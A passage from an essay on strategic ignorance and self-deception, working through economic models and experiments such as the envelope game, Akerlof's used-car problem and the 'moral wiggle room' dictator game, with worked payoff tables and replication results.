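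Suppose a woman plans to retrain next year. She values the effort at minus 5 and success at 20, but when she has to begin, she will count the future at half its value. She will then go ahead only if her chance of success is above 50 per cent, since 10 (half of 20) times that chance must exceed 5. By her present standards, a chance above 25 per cent is enough. A free aptitude test could show whether her chance is good (90 per cent) or poor, and she thinks the two equally likely. The table shows whether she should take the test for two possible values of the poor chance.

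| Poor chance of success | Average payoff without the test | Average payoff with the test |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8 | 6.5 |
| 15% | 5.5 | 6.5 |

If the poor chance is 40 per cent, her overall chance without the test is 65 per cent, which is enough to get her started. After a bad result she would give up, though she now thinks retraining would still be worthwhile, so she is better off not knowing. If the poor chance is 15 per cent, a bad result would rightly stop her from retraining. Ignorance therefore helps when bad news would discourage her from worthwhile efforts more than it would save her from hopeless ones. Good's theorem does not apply to her, just as it does not apply to the timid investor.

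She may also have taken the test already. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people can forget bad news, but they know they do this and allow for it. Some forgetting can still help her, but too much destroys the value of her good news. If effort in the 40 per cent case costs 7 instead of 5, she needs a chance above 70 per cent to begin. If she always remembers bad results, she averages 5.5. If she forgets half of them, she is 73 per cent confident when she remembers none, which is just enough to begin, and her average rises to 5.75. If she forgets all of them, she learns nothing from remembering none, so her confidence stays at 65 per cent and she never begins, even when she did well.

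Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti showed in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (2000) that ignorance can also help a person resist temptation. Suppose smoking gives a man an immediate pleasure of 4, and he thinks the later harm is equally likely to be 12 or 6. He counts future harm at half its value, so the average harm of 9 counts as 4.5, and he abstains. If he learned that the harm was 6, he would count it as 3 and start smoking, although by his calmer judgement he would lose 2 by doing so. If he learned that it was 12, he would still abstain. He therefore does better not to find out, even if doing so would take no effort or money. Someone who learns gradually may likewise want to stop learning once he is worried enough to abstain.

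Ignorance here protects an exaggerated fear. The man who abstains may overestimate the harm of smoking, whereas the woman who retrains may overestimate her own ability. The need for self-control favours optimism about efforts that bring benefits later and pessimism about pleasures that do harm later, rather than optimism in general. A theory that explains overconfidence by motivation should therefore predict that people are pessimistic about many of their temptations.

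Evidence that overconfidence motivates people is mixed. In the Australian school, boys who were overconfident about sport reported more hours of practice a year later, but they did not take up more sports or improve their results. Overconfidence about intelligence predicted neither higher marks nor higher teacher ratings of effort. A longer study, *Childhood confidence, schooling, and the labor market* (Page and Ruebeck, 2022), found more favourable results. It used an American household survey to compare children's confidence about mathematics at ages 8 to 11 with their outcomes 22 years later. Among children with the same measured ability, the more confident ones were more likely to finish school and university, earned more and were less often unemployed. About one child in five had a markedly biased view of their ability.

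Confidence may have kept these children working at mathematics. It may also have impressed their teachers, which would support the other explanation. Or it may have reflected a talent that the tests missed. This kind of survey cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

Researchers have also tested whether confident people avoid information. Overcoming Bias' *Overconfidence Signals* quotes a study in which 1,016 people judged how well they had done on two cognitive tests compared with others. If people want to protect a good opinion of themselves, those with the highest opinion should be least willing to find out more, because they have the most to lose. The data contradicted this prediction, and the researchers concluded that it was more likely that people were trying to impress others. This counts against theories in which a good self-image is valuable in itself. It is less damaging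 to Bénabou and Tirole, whose argument applies only to people who still have to make an effort and might be discouraged by bad news.

### Changing the decision rule instead

Pinker's main objection to these arguments is that selection should change a person's decision rule and leave her beliefs accurate. The rule determines how good she must believe her chances are before she acts. If she acts too rarely, selection could make her more optimistic or make her willing to act at lower odds. Pinker argues that the second is better because she will need the same belief for other decisions.

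In one of his examples, someone who wants a warmer house can turn up the thermostat. Altering the thermometer to read too low would also make the heating run longer, but it would mislead anyone who used the thermometer to decide what to wear or whether the pipes might freeze. His other example is a venture with a 35 per cent chance of success. If it is worth trying at those odds, a well-designed mind would try it while knowing the odds.

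The false belief can lead a person to turn down protection worth buying, as some invented figures show. Suppose she has a 35 per cent chance of success, and that success pays 60 and failure costs 20, so the venture is worth 8 on average. For another 8, she can buy a fallback that covers the whole loss if she fails. The fallback would save her 13 on average, so it is worth buying. If she thinks her chance of success is 65 per cent, she will expect it to save her only 7 and will not buy it.

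| Belief about success | Acts if the chance is above | Enters the venture | Buys the fallback | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% (accurate) | 50% | No | No | 0 |
| 65% (inflated) | 50% | Yes | No | 8 |
| 35% (accurate) | 30% | Yes | Yes | 13 |

Optimism is better than excessive caution here, but a bolder decision rule is better still. Scientific American makes a similar point about the idea that people overrate themselves to stay motivated, arguing that evolution could have made them more motivated without distorting their view of reality. The objection also applies to Johnson and Fowler's animals, which need to overrate themselves only because they claim a resource when they think they are stronger. They would not need to if they claimed it whenever they expected to benefit.

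Pinker accepts one exception, when other people can detect what someone believes. A job applicant who is ready to act on a 35 per cent chance may still look doubtful to an interviewer, and her readiness to act will not help if her doubt shows. This reply keeps Trivers's original theory intact, but it has to assume that beliefs show. If people respond only to what she says and how boldly she says it, she could follow a rule such as "speak confidently at interviews" and keep an accurate view of her chances. The argument therefore depends again on how well listeners can tell a sincere speaker from one who is knowingly deceiving them.

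Economists reply instead that a person cannot always choose the rule she will later follow. The woman who plans to retrain already has the right rule, since she thinks any chance above 25 per cent is good enough, but when the time comes she will demand 50 per cent. She cannot make her later self as patient as she is now, but she can influence what her later self knows. If she could pay a deposit that she would lose by giving up, she might not need to avoid the test.

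That answer works well for someone whose impatience is fixed, but it is weaker as an account of evolution, because natural selection shaped the impatience as well as the belief. If giving up too soon left our ancestors with fewer descendants, selection could have made them more patient instead of making them ignorant. Defenders would have to show that impatience was useful in other ways, perhaps because distant rewards often failed to arrive, or that selection could not easily change it.

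Biologists have generalised this last possibility in error management theory, which holds that when one kind of mistake does much more harm than another, selection should favour minds that lean towards the less harmful one. A smoke alarm, for example, should be oversensitive because a missed fire is far worse than a false alarm. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, explain that on this theory a cognitive bias may be a design feature instead of a flaw. But leaning towards the less harmful mistake requires only a cautious or bold decision rule, so the theory does not by itself explain biased beliefs. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of Error*, add that biases may be the best way to manage errors under cognitive and evolutionary constraints.

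Such a constraint could reverse Pinker's argument. He points out that many decisions use the same belief, but the same decision rule may also apply to many beliefs. Imagine an animal that fights a rival or crosses a flooded river whenever it thinks it is more likely than not to succeed. A mutation that lowered this threshold to 30 per cent would make it fight more often, but it would also make it enter rivers where it would probably drown. A mutation that made it overrate its strength in fights would do less harm. This reply is coherent, but it works only if minds are built so that a rule is harder to adjust for one purpose than a belief is. People do seem able to vary their thresholds, since the same person may accept long odds in a lottery and refuse them in surgery.

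### Separating biased beliefs from biased behaviour

Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, think that much of this debate confuses cognitive biases with outcome biases. A cognitive bias is a distortion in what an individual believes, while an outcome bias is a departure from the behaviour that would serve it best. Outcome biases are harmful by definition, but a cognitive bias need not be, because a distorted belief combined with a suitable decision rule can produce the best available behaviour. For example, an animal's overestimate of its strength can cancel out its excessive caution about fighting. Marshall and colleagues argue that theories based on winning conflicts or deceiving others do not yet explain enough, and that a better theory would require studying how the mechanisms that produce behaviour limit what can evolve.

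The distinction also makes evidence harder to interpret. A person who enters a venture with a 35 per cent chance of success may believe the chance is 65 per cent and act only above 50, or she may know it is 35 per cent and be willing to act above 30. An observer cannot tell which from her choice alone. Marshall and colleagues point out that it is difficult to collect evidence about cognitive biases because individuals experience them subjectively. The problem is worse in research on animals, which cannot report their beliefs.

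Researchers can separate the explanations by observing another decision that depends on the same belief but has different stakes. For example, someone who knows that she will probably fail should want to buy the fallback. Researchers can also pay people for accurate estimates, as the Munich experimenters did. Their participants overrated themselves even with no interview ahead, which suggests that optimism affects human beliefs as well as decision rules, even if a better-designed mind might work differently.

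However, people do not always overrate themselves. Experiments discussed in *The trouble with overconfidence* show that on difficult tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but wrongly think they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they tend to underestimate their scores but wrongly think they did better than others. One explanation is that people know little about their own performance and even less about anyone else's. A student who found a test hard knows she did badly, but may not realise everyone else did too.

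This pattern fits poorly with an evolutionary theory of contests, in which the belief that matters is a person's view of how they compare with a rival. If selection had favoured a general tendency to overrate oneself against others, people should show it on hard tasks too. The theory could still be right about particular abilities, or about situations in which a person has someone to impress or a valuable prize to claim. To check this, experimenters would need to vary task difficulty and the rewards for seeming confident in the same experiment, and see whether people with an audience still rank themselves below others when the task is hard.

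## Visible ignorance in bargaining and cooperation

Pinker granted that a false belief could serve someone better than a bold decision rule when other people can detect what she believes. She may also gain without believing anything false when other people respond to what she does not know.

The economist Thomas Schelling described several such cases in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A threat gives someone a reason to comply, so it fails against a person who never receives it or cannot understand it. Schelling observed that patients in mental hospitals often seem to cultivate attitudes that make the staff's disciplinary threats less effective, and that a cultivated inability to hear or understand can be an advantage. In another example, two parachutists land far apart and have to meet. If one announces his position by radio and adds that his receiver is broken, the other has to do all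 the walking, because he has no way to argue.

Ignorance protects a blackmail victim only if the blackmailer knows about it. Suppose a blackmailer sends a man a letter demanding 30 and threatening to publish a secret. Publication would cost the victim 100 and the blackmailer 10. If the victim receives the letter and believes the threat, he will pay. If the letter goes astray and the blackmailer knows this, he keeps quiet, because publishing would cost him 10 and bring him nothing. But if he wrongly thinks the letter arrived, he may publish to show that he carries out his threats, and the victim loses 100 without having had the chance to pay.

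### A seller who does better by not checking

Information can also harm its holder when nobody makes a threat. Suppose a car's gearbox is equally likely to be sound or faulty. The car is worth 8 to its owner and 10 to a buyer if the gearbox is sound, and 2 and 4 if it is faulty. The going price is 6. The buyer cannot inspect the gearbox, but she can see whether the owner has had it checked.

An owner who has not checked values the car at 5 on average, so he accepts an offer of 6 and gains 1. The car is worth 7 to the buyer on average, so she also gains 1. If she offers 6 to an owner who has checked, he sells a faulty car but keeps a sound one. He gains 4 half the time, or 2 on average. Half the time, the buyer pays 6 for a car worth 4 to her, so she loses 1 on average. In the table, the first number in each cell is the owner's average gain and the second is the buyer's.

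| | Buyer offers 6 | Buyer walks away |
|---|---|---|
| Owner has not checked | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Owner has checked | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

In either column, the buyer's behaviour is fixed and the owner does at least as well by checking as by not checking, as Good's theorem implies. But when the buyer can see whether he has checked, she offers 6 if he has not and walks away if he has, so checking in front of her lowers his gain from 1 to 0.

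A different price would not restore what the seller has lost. He would need at least 8 to sell a sound car, and a buyer who paid 8 for either kind would get a car worth only 7 on average. They could agree on 3 for a faulty car, but he would then gain 1 only when the car is faulty, which is half the time.

The economist George Akerlof made this problem famous in a 1970 paper whose main example was the used-car market. The owner suffers because he cannot share what he knows. If he could show the buyer a mechanic's report that she trusted, they could trade a sound car at 9 and a faulty one at 3. He would gain 1 either way, as he does when neither of them knows the car's condition.

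The earlier seller, who convinced himself that his gearbox was sound, gained by misleading the buyer. This owner correctly thinks that the gearbox has an even chance of being faulty, the buyer knows that the owner knows no more than that, and both gain from the sale. In such conditions, natural selection could favour a reluctance to find out without favouring error or deceit.

### The envelope game

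Not knowing can also make someone a more trustworthy partner. In his 1971 paper on reciprocal altruism, Trivers warned against people who make amends out of calculation, because the same calculation may lead them to cheat when circumstances are more favourable. In *Cooperate without looking*, Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) modelled this idea as a game. In their example, a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper impresses us, while one who first asks how many pages it has makes us wary.

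In each round of the game, the first player receives a sealed envelope that contains the size of her temptation to let her partner down. She may open it or leave it sealed, and then she cooperates or defects. Her partner sees both choices and either ends the relationship or lets it continue. The payoffs depend on seven quantities:

- a is what she gets in a round when she cooperates.
- cₗ and cₕ are what she gets by defecting when the temptation is low or high. Both are larger than a.
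- p is the probability that the temptation is low, which is more than a half.
- w is the probability of another round if her partner continues.
- b is her partner's gain when she cooperates, and d is his payoff when she defects, which is negative.

Hoffman and colleagues show that cooperating without looking is stable, if the partner leaves anyone who looks, when

a/(1 − w) ≥ p·cₗ + (1 − p)·cₕ

The left side is the value of the relationship to her. She gets a now, another a with probability w, another with probability w², and so on, for an expected total of a/(1 − w). The right side is what she would get on average from a single defection. The average matters because her partner will leave if she opens the envelope, so once she has looked she has nothing more to lose and may as well defect whether the temptation is high or low.

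If her partner minded only defection, she could open every envelope and defect when the temptation was large. She would then always cooperate only if the relationship's value, a/(1 − w), were at least as large as the largest temptation, cₕ. Not looking therefore matters when the relationship's value lies between the average temptation and the largest one, provided that p·b + (1 − p)·d is negative, meaning her partner would rather have no relationship than one with somebody who defects whenever the temptation is high.

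Suppose she gets 2 by cooperating and the chance of another round is 80 per cent, which makes the relationship worth 10. She gets 3 by defecting when the temptation is low, which is 80 per cent of the time, and 30 when it is high. The average temptation is 2.4 plus 6, or 8.4, which is less than 10, so the condition holds. If her partner gains 2 when she cooperates and loses 12 when she defects, he loses an average of 0.8 a round if she cooperates only when the temptation is low. The table gives her total payoff from four strategies.

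| Her strategy | Partner leaves if she looks | Partner leaves only if she defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate without looking | 10 | 10 |
| Look, then always cooperate | 2 | 10 |
| Look, then cooperate only if the temptation is low | 7.6 | 21.1 |
| Always defect | 8.4 | 8.4 |

A player does best to keep the envelope sealed if her partner would leave when she looks. If he is more tolerant, she does best to look and wait for a high temptation to defect, which leaves him worse off.

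The margin in this example is narrow. If high temptations came up 30 per cent of the time instead of 20, the average temptation would be 11.1 and she would defect. She would also defect if the largest temptation rose to 40, or if the chance of another round fell to 70 per cent. If the largest temptation were below 10, she would never want to defect and her partner would have no reason to mind her looking. Hoffman and colleagues make the same point about a business partner who would lose more by ending a valuable partnership than he could gain by cheating.

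A weakness of the argument is that while nobody looks, a partner does equally well whether he would leave anyone who looks or only those who defect. Hoffman and colleagues answer that if there is even a small chance that the other person will look, he does better to leave when she does. They also simulated populations in which strategies spread according to their payoffs, as they might through genetic evolution, learning or imitation. Some populations settled on defection and others on cooperation without looking. The second outcome lasted only where enough partners would leave people who looked. With the numbers used here, at least 82 per cent would have to be willing to do so, which is a lot to expect when they would seldom need to.

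A later paper, *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015), dropped the repeated rounds. In its model, people who do not look at the payoffs become more attractive partners because they show that a high temptation will not sway them.

### Love, friendship and not doing the sum

The envelope can stand for a person's own thoughts. A woman whose friend falls ill may have all the facts she needs to work out how much she would give up by caring for him. Leaving the envelope sealed then means not working this out. This is withheld deliberation, because she refrains for the sake of the friendship and not to save effort.

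Hoffman and colleagues use the game to explain why friends do not keep count of favours, why voters distrust politicians who follow the polls, and why people are shocked by someone who even considers selling a child. They cite research in which observers judged a person more harshly the longer he thought about such a trade, even if he eventually refused. The game fits these cases, but other explanations may too. For example, a friend who repays a favour at once may offend because he seems eager to be rid of the debt.

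They also use it to explain love, which the economist Robert Frank had explained differently in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Frank argued that emotions commit people to acts that go against their immediate interests. Someone in love stays even when a more suitable partner comes along, and angry people take revenge even when it does them more harm than good. Other people can see these emotions and treat the person accordingly. Critics replied that selection could produce people who are truly in love at first but later leave.

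Hoffman and colleagues think their account needs a more realistic assumption, namely that a person in love can still leave but cannot hide it when she weighs the alternatives. On this view, suggesting a prenuptial agreement damages a relationship because it shows that someone has been considering those alternatives. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet shown that people cannot learn to display love while still weighing its drawbacks.

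### Experiments on uncalculating help

If people avoid calculating in order to win trust, they should calculate less when others are watching. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested this in two experiments in *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness*. In one, participants could find out the exact cost of helping before deciding whether to help. In the other, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. Participants calculated less when others could observe how they decided, and those who helped without calculating were trusted more and proved more trustworthy.

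Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, tried to replicate one central result from each of 26 papers, including Jordan and colleagues'. For that paper, they recruited 1,826 people, compared with 735 in the original, and found no statistically significant effect. Their estimate also differed from the original by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.039). They tested only one of the paper's results, so the failure does not extend to everything Jordan and colleagues reported.

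Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, tested the separate claims with 1,306 pairs of British adults. A journal accepted their plans before they collected the data. The first player in each pair had 10p and read about someone who had been cheated out of the same amount. She could pay to help the victim. She knew this would cost between nothing and 10p, and could choose to check the exact price first. Her partner then decided how much of his own 10p to entrust to her. The experimenters tripled what he sent, and she chose how much to return. In half the pairs, he could take into account whether she had checked the price.

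When partners could not see whether the first player checked, 78 per cent of first players did, compared with 69 per cent when partners could see. A gap that large would very rarely arise by chance, so the result supports this part of the original claim. The table compares helpers who did and did not check.

| | Did not check | Checked |
|---|---|---|
| Share that partners entrusted to them | 63.4% | 60.6% |
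| The same, among partners who understood the game well | 68.3% | 62.7% |
| Share that they gave back | 48.7% | 43.5% |

Helpers who ignored the price were more trustworthy, but the evidence that partners trusted them more is weaker. The 5.2-point gap in what helpers gave back is much more certain than the 2.8-point gap in trust, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), although a second, Bayesian analysis favoured a real effect. The trust gap was larger among those who understood the game well, but only just statistically significant.

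A simple calculation suggests why ignoring the price can be an honest sign of keenness to help. Suppose every price from 0 to 10p is equally likely. If helping is worth 8p to someone, checking the price gains her only 0.2p on average, because she would refuse only if it were above 8p. If helping is worth 5p to her, checking gains her 1.25p. An extra 2.8 points of trust comes to about 0.85p after tripling, and she keeps about 0.4p if she gives back half. That is more than the 0.2p she loses by not checking if she is keen to help, but less than the 1.25p she loses if she is lukewarm.

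Engeler and Raihani also ran a version in which the first player could pay to punish the cheat. Again, fewer people checked the price when their partners could see, 54 per cent compared with 67 per cent. But partners did not trust punishers more for not checking. People apparently avoided looking calculating even when it gained them no trust, which suggests a general habit rather than a shrewd guess about what the partner would reward.

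Hoffman and colleagues cited findings that people cooperate more when they decide quickly, including a 2012 study by Rand, Greene and Nowak. The *Registered Replication Report* on that study found that people under time pressure gave about 10 percentage points more, but only when it excluded those who did not keep to the time limits. Its overall results suggest that the exclusions produced this gap and that hurrying does not make people more generous. A quick decision could still be a sign of generosity, because a generous person may need no time to decide.

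### Where the advantage disappears

The benefits of ignorance in these cases depend on other people being able to see whether someone has looked. If the car owner checks in secret, he gains 2 instead of the 1 he gets by not checking, and the buyer loses. In the envelope game, a player who could look unseen would make 21.1 instead of 10. To deter her, her partner would have to catch at least 62.5 per cent of her secret looks. Judges in the experiments on lying caught only 47 per cent of lies and wrongly suspected many truthful speakers.

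Looking usually leaves more evidence than lying, since the owner has to take the car to a mechanic and the colleague has to ask about the pages. Thinking leaves much less evidence. Hoffman and colleagues note that people who deliberate react more slowly, and that their pupils widen and their hearts beat faster, but a friend at dinner is unlikely to measure these changes. If a person could weigh the costs without being aware of it, she could look while sincerely appearing not to. That would be the kind of self-deception Trivers described, and it would mislead her partner after all.

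People can also feign ignorance. The car buyer can tolerate some of this, because she still breaks even if half the owners who claim not to have checked actually have. But a secret check improves each owner's result by 1, so they will all go to the mechanic unless he charges more than that. Buyers will then stop making offers, and even an owner who really hasn't checked will lose his sale. Claims of ignorance are therefore easier to believe when checking is expensive.

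Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014) show in *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness* that real ignorance makes generosity more convincing as a sign of trustworthiness. Their participants divided money with another person, generously or meanly, before playing a trust game that only some of them knew was coming. Generosity won the most trust when the giver had not known about the trust game and the partner could see how the giver had actually behaved. When participants could only report how they had behaved, the mean ones lied and then betrayed those who trusted them.

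Even real and visible ignorance can become ruinous if the stakes change. If the largest temptation in the envelope game rises from 30 to 200, the average temptation becomes 42.4, more than four times what the relationship is worth. A player who knew this would stop cooperating, but one who never looks may not find out. Hoffman and colleagues expect people to fall out of love after a lasting change in their alternatives but not after a single temptation. For this to happen, people must learn of the change in some way that does not count as looking.

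The game also understates the danger, because cooperating always gives the player a payoff of 2, and the worst she can do is miss an opportunity. A man who guarantees a friend's debts without asking how large they are may lose his house, and no later round will make up for the loss. Schelling's parachutist takes a similar risk, because the broken receiver that spares him the walk would also keep him from hearing a warning that soldiers were coming.

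## Ignorance as an excuse

Not knowing can also protect someone from blame later. A car owner who never had the gearbox checked can truthfully tell an angry buyer that he did not know it was faulty. Even if nobody complains, the excuse may help him keep thinking of himself as honest. Economists study such excuses with a game in which a player can take a little more money without finding out whether this costs a stranger a lot.

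### A button that people leave unpressed

*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) introduced a version of the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, decides how much money she and a recipient each get. Option A pays the dictator $6 and option B pays her $5. Either option may give the recipient $1 or $5, depending on which of two equally likely sets of payoffs applies.

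| | If their interests conflict | If their interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 for her, $1 for the recipient | $6 for her, $5 for the recipient |
| Option B | $5 for her, $5 for the recipient | $5 for her, $1 for the recipient |

Before choosing, the dictator can click a button to see, for free, which set applies. Dictators in a comparison group knew from the start that their interests conflicted with the recipient's. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, report that 44 per cent of those with a button chose without pressing it. Dana and colleagues found that dictators with a button were significantly less generous than those in the comparison group.

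This is odd if people care only about who gets what. Suppose a dictator values each dollar the recipient gets at 50 cents of her own. If she knows that their interests conflict, she will choose B, which is worth $7.50 to her, over A, which is worth $6.50. If she does not look, her better choice is A, which is worth $7.50 on average. If she looks, her choice is worth $7.50 when their interests conflict and $8.50 when they agree, or $8 on average. The free look is therefore worth 50 cents to her, as we would expect from Good's theorem. Only people who would take the $6 anyway have nothing to gain by looking, so the button should not make generosity rarer.

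Dana and colleagues concluded that when the consequences of their choices are clear, many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair to themselves or others.

### What the ignorant would have done

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues, 2023), the first meta-analysis of such experiments, pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants and found that 40 per cent avoided information they could easily have had. Linh Vu, the lead author, writes in an article for SPSP that 55 per cent of people chose generously when they were told the consequences, compared with 39 per cent when they had to ask.

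To find out whether people wanted an excuse, Vu and colleagues compared those who asked for the information with those who were given it without asking. Those who asked were 7 percentage points more likely to choose generously. If people failed to ask only because they were distracted or confused, those who asked should have been no more generous. In Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, the researchers accept that some people may have unintentionally failed to click the button, but conclude that people avoid information at least partly to shield themselves from their own judgement.

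The same figures give a rough estimate of how many people who did not look would have given if told. About 60 per cent of people looked, and about 62 per cent of those would give. For the overall share of givers to be 55 per cent, about 45 per cent of those who did not look would also have given if told. This group makes up 18 per cent of all participants, which roughly matches the fall in generosity. The estimate assumes that choosing to look does not make anyone more generous.

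This 18 per cent could be excuse-seekers or people who paid no attention to the button. Both would take the $6, so the 7-point difference cannot separate them. A selfish person has no use for the information and may leave the button alone without wanting an excuse. That alone would make the people who press it more generous than average. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) object to another part of the argument, that the ignorant must be selfish because they usually choose selfishly. Anyone who has not looked does best to take the $6, whatever the reason for not looking.

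### Whether the ignorant escape punishment

Von Hippel and Trivers claim that a self-deceiver may face less retribution because he can honestly say he made a mistake. In *Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?*, Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014) added to the game a third party who saw the dictator's decision and the resulting payoffs and could punish her. Third parties punished the dictator less for an unfair outcome if she had not looked than if she had looked first and then caused it.

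Some of this leniency is reasonable. By the estimate above, "I would have acted differently if I had known" is true of nearly half the people who do not look, and of nobody who looks and takes the $6 at the recipient's expense. But it is also true of an excuse-seeker, who would have given if she had faced the facts but deliberately avoided them. In a review of how people blame the wilfully ignorant, Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan propose that blame depends on several kinds of inference, including what observers conclude about the ignorant person. A buyer who learns that the seller put off seeing a mechanic because he feared the report may therefore be less forgiving than one who thinks the seller never considered an inspection.

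The punishment experiment only partly supports von Hippel and Trivers's claim. The dictators who did not look held no false belief, since they knew a conflict was as likely as not. A seller who has persuaded himself that a grinding gearbox is sound must convince people that he honestly misread the evidence. That is harder than showing that he never had any. The third parties could also see whether the dictator had looked, whereas a buyer usually has only the seller's word about whether he did.

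Even if ignorance earns leniency, this may not be why people choose it. According to Scientific American, participants in most of these experiments were anonymous to one another, and the researchers could not tell who had chosen what. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment on the original paper, Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed its results in a double-blind experiment designed to rule out other explanations. Grossman and Hua describe a large cross-cultural study by Catherine Molho and colleagues, which found no effect of shaming by others. These experiments give more support to the idea that people make the excuse to themselves, though people who grew up among watchful neighbours may still make excuses from habit when nobody is looking.

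### Keeping a good opinion of oneself

In self-signalling, a person acts, or avoids knowledge, to keep a good opinion of herself. This assumes that she cannot inspect her motives directly and must judge her character partly from what she does, as a stranger would. In 2017, Zachary Grossman and Joël van der Weele used the hidden-information game to test for a Bayesian form of self-signalling, in which the person draws the correct conclusions from her own behaviour.

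The pooled figures can illustrate this. Suppose a dictator wants to see herself as someone who would give if she knew the recipient's interests conflicted with her own.

- If she sees a conflict and gives, she is certain that she is a giver.
- If she sees a conflict and takes the $6, she is certain that she is not.
- If she looks and finds no conflict, she learns only that she is someone who looks, and 62 per cent of those are givers.
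- If she does not look, she belongs to a group of whom 45 per cent are givers.

Suppose also that being certain that she is a giver is worth $1.20 to her, and being less certain is worth proportionately less. For simplicity, she does not care about the recipient's money for its own sake.

| What she does | Average money | Average confidence that she is a giver | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not look, takes $6 | $6.00 | 45% | $6.54 |
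| Looks, gives if there is a conflict | $5.50 | 81% | $6.47 |
| Looks, takes $6 regardless | $6.00 | 31% | $6.37 |

She does best not to look. But she would have given if the experimenter had told her of a conflict, because she values $5 and a clear conscience at $6.20 and the alternative at only $6. Not looking lowers her self-respect, but by less than knowingly taking the money would.

Whether people avoid knowing depends on how much they care about their self-image. If being a giver is worth less than $1 to someone, she will take the $6 even when she knows of a conflict. If it is worth more than about $1.39, she will look, and give if she finds a conflict. Only those in between give when told of a conflict but prefer not to know. The evidence fits this prediction. Tho Pesch and colleagues measured how much people generally care about others' payoffs. Those who gave when they could see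 the consequences, but not when they could avoid seeing them, scored between the consistently generous and the consistently selfish. They note that Grossman and van der Weele also found this behaviour most likely among people who were neither firmly generous nor firmly selfish.

Nobody in the example believes anything false. The dictator knows that not looking is a mildly bad sign, so she lowers her opinion of herself. Players' confidence is correct on average, as it was in the example of the person who stopped gathering evidence once the news was good. Her behaviour still counts as self-deception in von Hippel and Trivers's broad sense, because she avoids evidence that could force her to choose between money and a welcome view of herself. To think better of herself than she deserves, she would have to forget that she had a button, or persuade herself that she had not noticed it.

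### How much is inattention

Some dictators may simply not notice the button, or not bother with it. Grossman and Hua describe an experiment in which Grossman varied what happened if participants did nothing. Ignorance was most common when it was the default, much less common when participants had to choose whether to look, and rarest when they would see the payoffs unless they declined. In another experiment, putting the decision to look and the choice of payoffs on separate screens also reduced ignorance substantially, although a similar change had made almost no difference in earlier work.

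These results do not prove that ignorance is accidental. Someone who clicks a button marked "don't show me" will find it harder to claim she never thought about the recipient, so a person looking for an excuse may prefer a default that lets her do nothing. Grossman and Hua point out that people readily overcome the default when ignorance no longer excuses selfishness. Larson and Capra found high levels of ignorance even when participants had to choose it actively.

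Some studies have found that people stayed ignorant even when it lost them money, which is harder to explain by inattention. The British Psychological Society reports that in some of the studies behind the meta-analysis, 20 to 40 per cent of participants said they would pay to remain ignorant of the harm they might do. Grossman and Hua describe an experiment by Soraperra and colleagues in which people could choose among advisers. Those who did not want to know sought out advisers who would keep quiet, so they had not simply overlooked the information.

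Christine Exley and Judd Kessler tried to measure how much of the avoidance comes from concern about self-image. They compared the usual game with one in which participants divided money between other people and so had no selfish choice to excuse. If people avoid information only to protect their self-image, they should not avoid it when their own money is not at stake, but many participants still did. According to Grossman and Hua's summary, image concerns explain some avoidance, but inattention and other factors also play a large role.

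Tho Pesch and colleagues observed the same 878 people, recruited online, in three situations over ten days. In one, participants chose between more money for themselves and more for a charity. In another, they divided money between two charities and had to weigh fairness against the total amount given. In the third, one charity's share was fixed, so the only sensible choice was the option that gave more to the other. In each situation, every participant made one choice with all the payoffs visible and one with some of them hidden behind a button.

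| What was at stake | Did not look | Change in choices when people could avoid looking |
|---|---|---|
| Own money against a charity's | 22.5% | 12.1 points |
| Fairness against the total given | 20.4% | 12.5 points |
| Nothing to weigh up | 13.5% | 5.7 points |

People avoided information almost as often when choosing between charities as when their own money was involved. Tho Pesch and colleagues suggest that some people dislike trade-offs and stay ignorant to avoid making them. This would explain why avoidance fell when there was no trade-off. The remaining 13.5 per cent seem to have been inattentive or uninterested.

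Tho Pesch and colleagues apply Exley and Kessler's method to their own data by subtracting the rate of avoidance when people chose between two charities from the rate when their own money was at stake. The difference is 2.1 percentage points, or about 9 per cent of the avoidance in the usual game. This may understate excuse-seeking, because some people avoided looking only when choosing between charities, which reduces the difference. Tho Pesch and colleagues also sorted participants by their whole pattern of choices. People who avoided looking only when their own money was at stake accounted for 41 per cent of the avoidance in the usual game. About half of them had given when the payoffs were visible, so by this measure about 21 per cent of the avoidance fits the pattern of seeking an excuse.

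Even that figure may be too high. A generous person who was distracted on a single day, when she happened to be playing for her own money, would have produced the same pattern. Of those who ever failed to look, 30 per cent did so only when their own money was at stake, but 16 per cent did so only when choosing between fairness and the total given, where there was no selfishness to excuse. If those 16 per cent were just distracted, about half of the supposed excuse-seekers may have been too. Tho Pesch and colleagues suggest instead that this smaller group, whose members were unusually generous, may have been leaving a hard choice between two good causes to chance.

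Participants in this sample also avoided information much less often than usual (22.5 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in the meta-analysis), partly because they avoided it less in later rounds. Excuse-seeking could account for more of the avoidance in other settings. It is probably one cause among several, and the usual game makes its role look larger than it is because inattentive people also end up with the $6.

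### Guilt as a cost of lying

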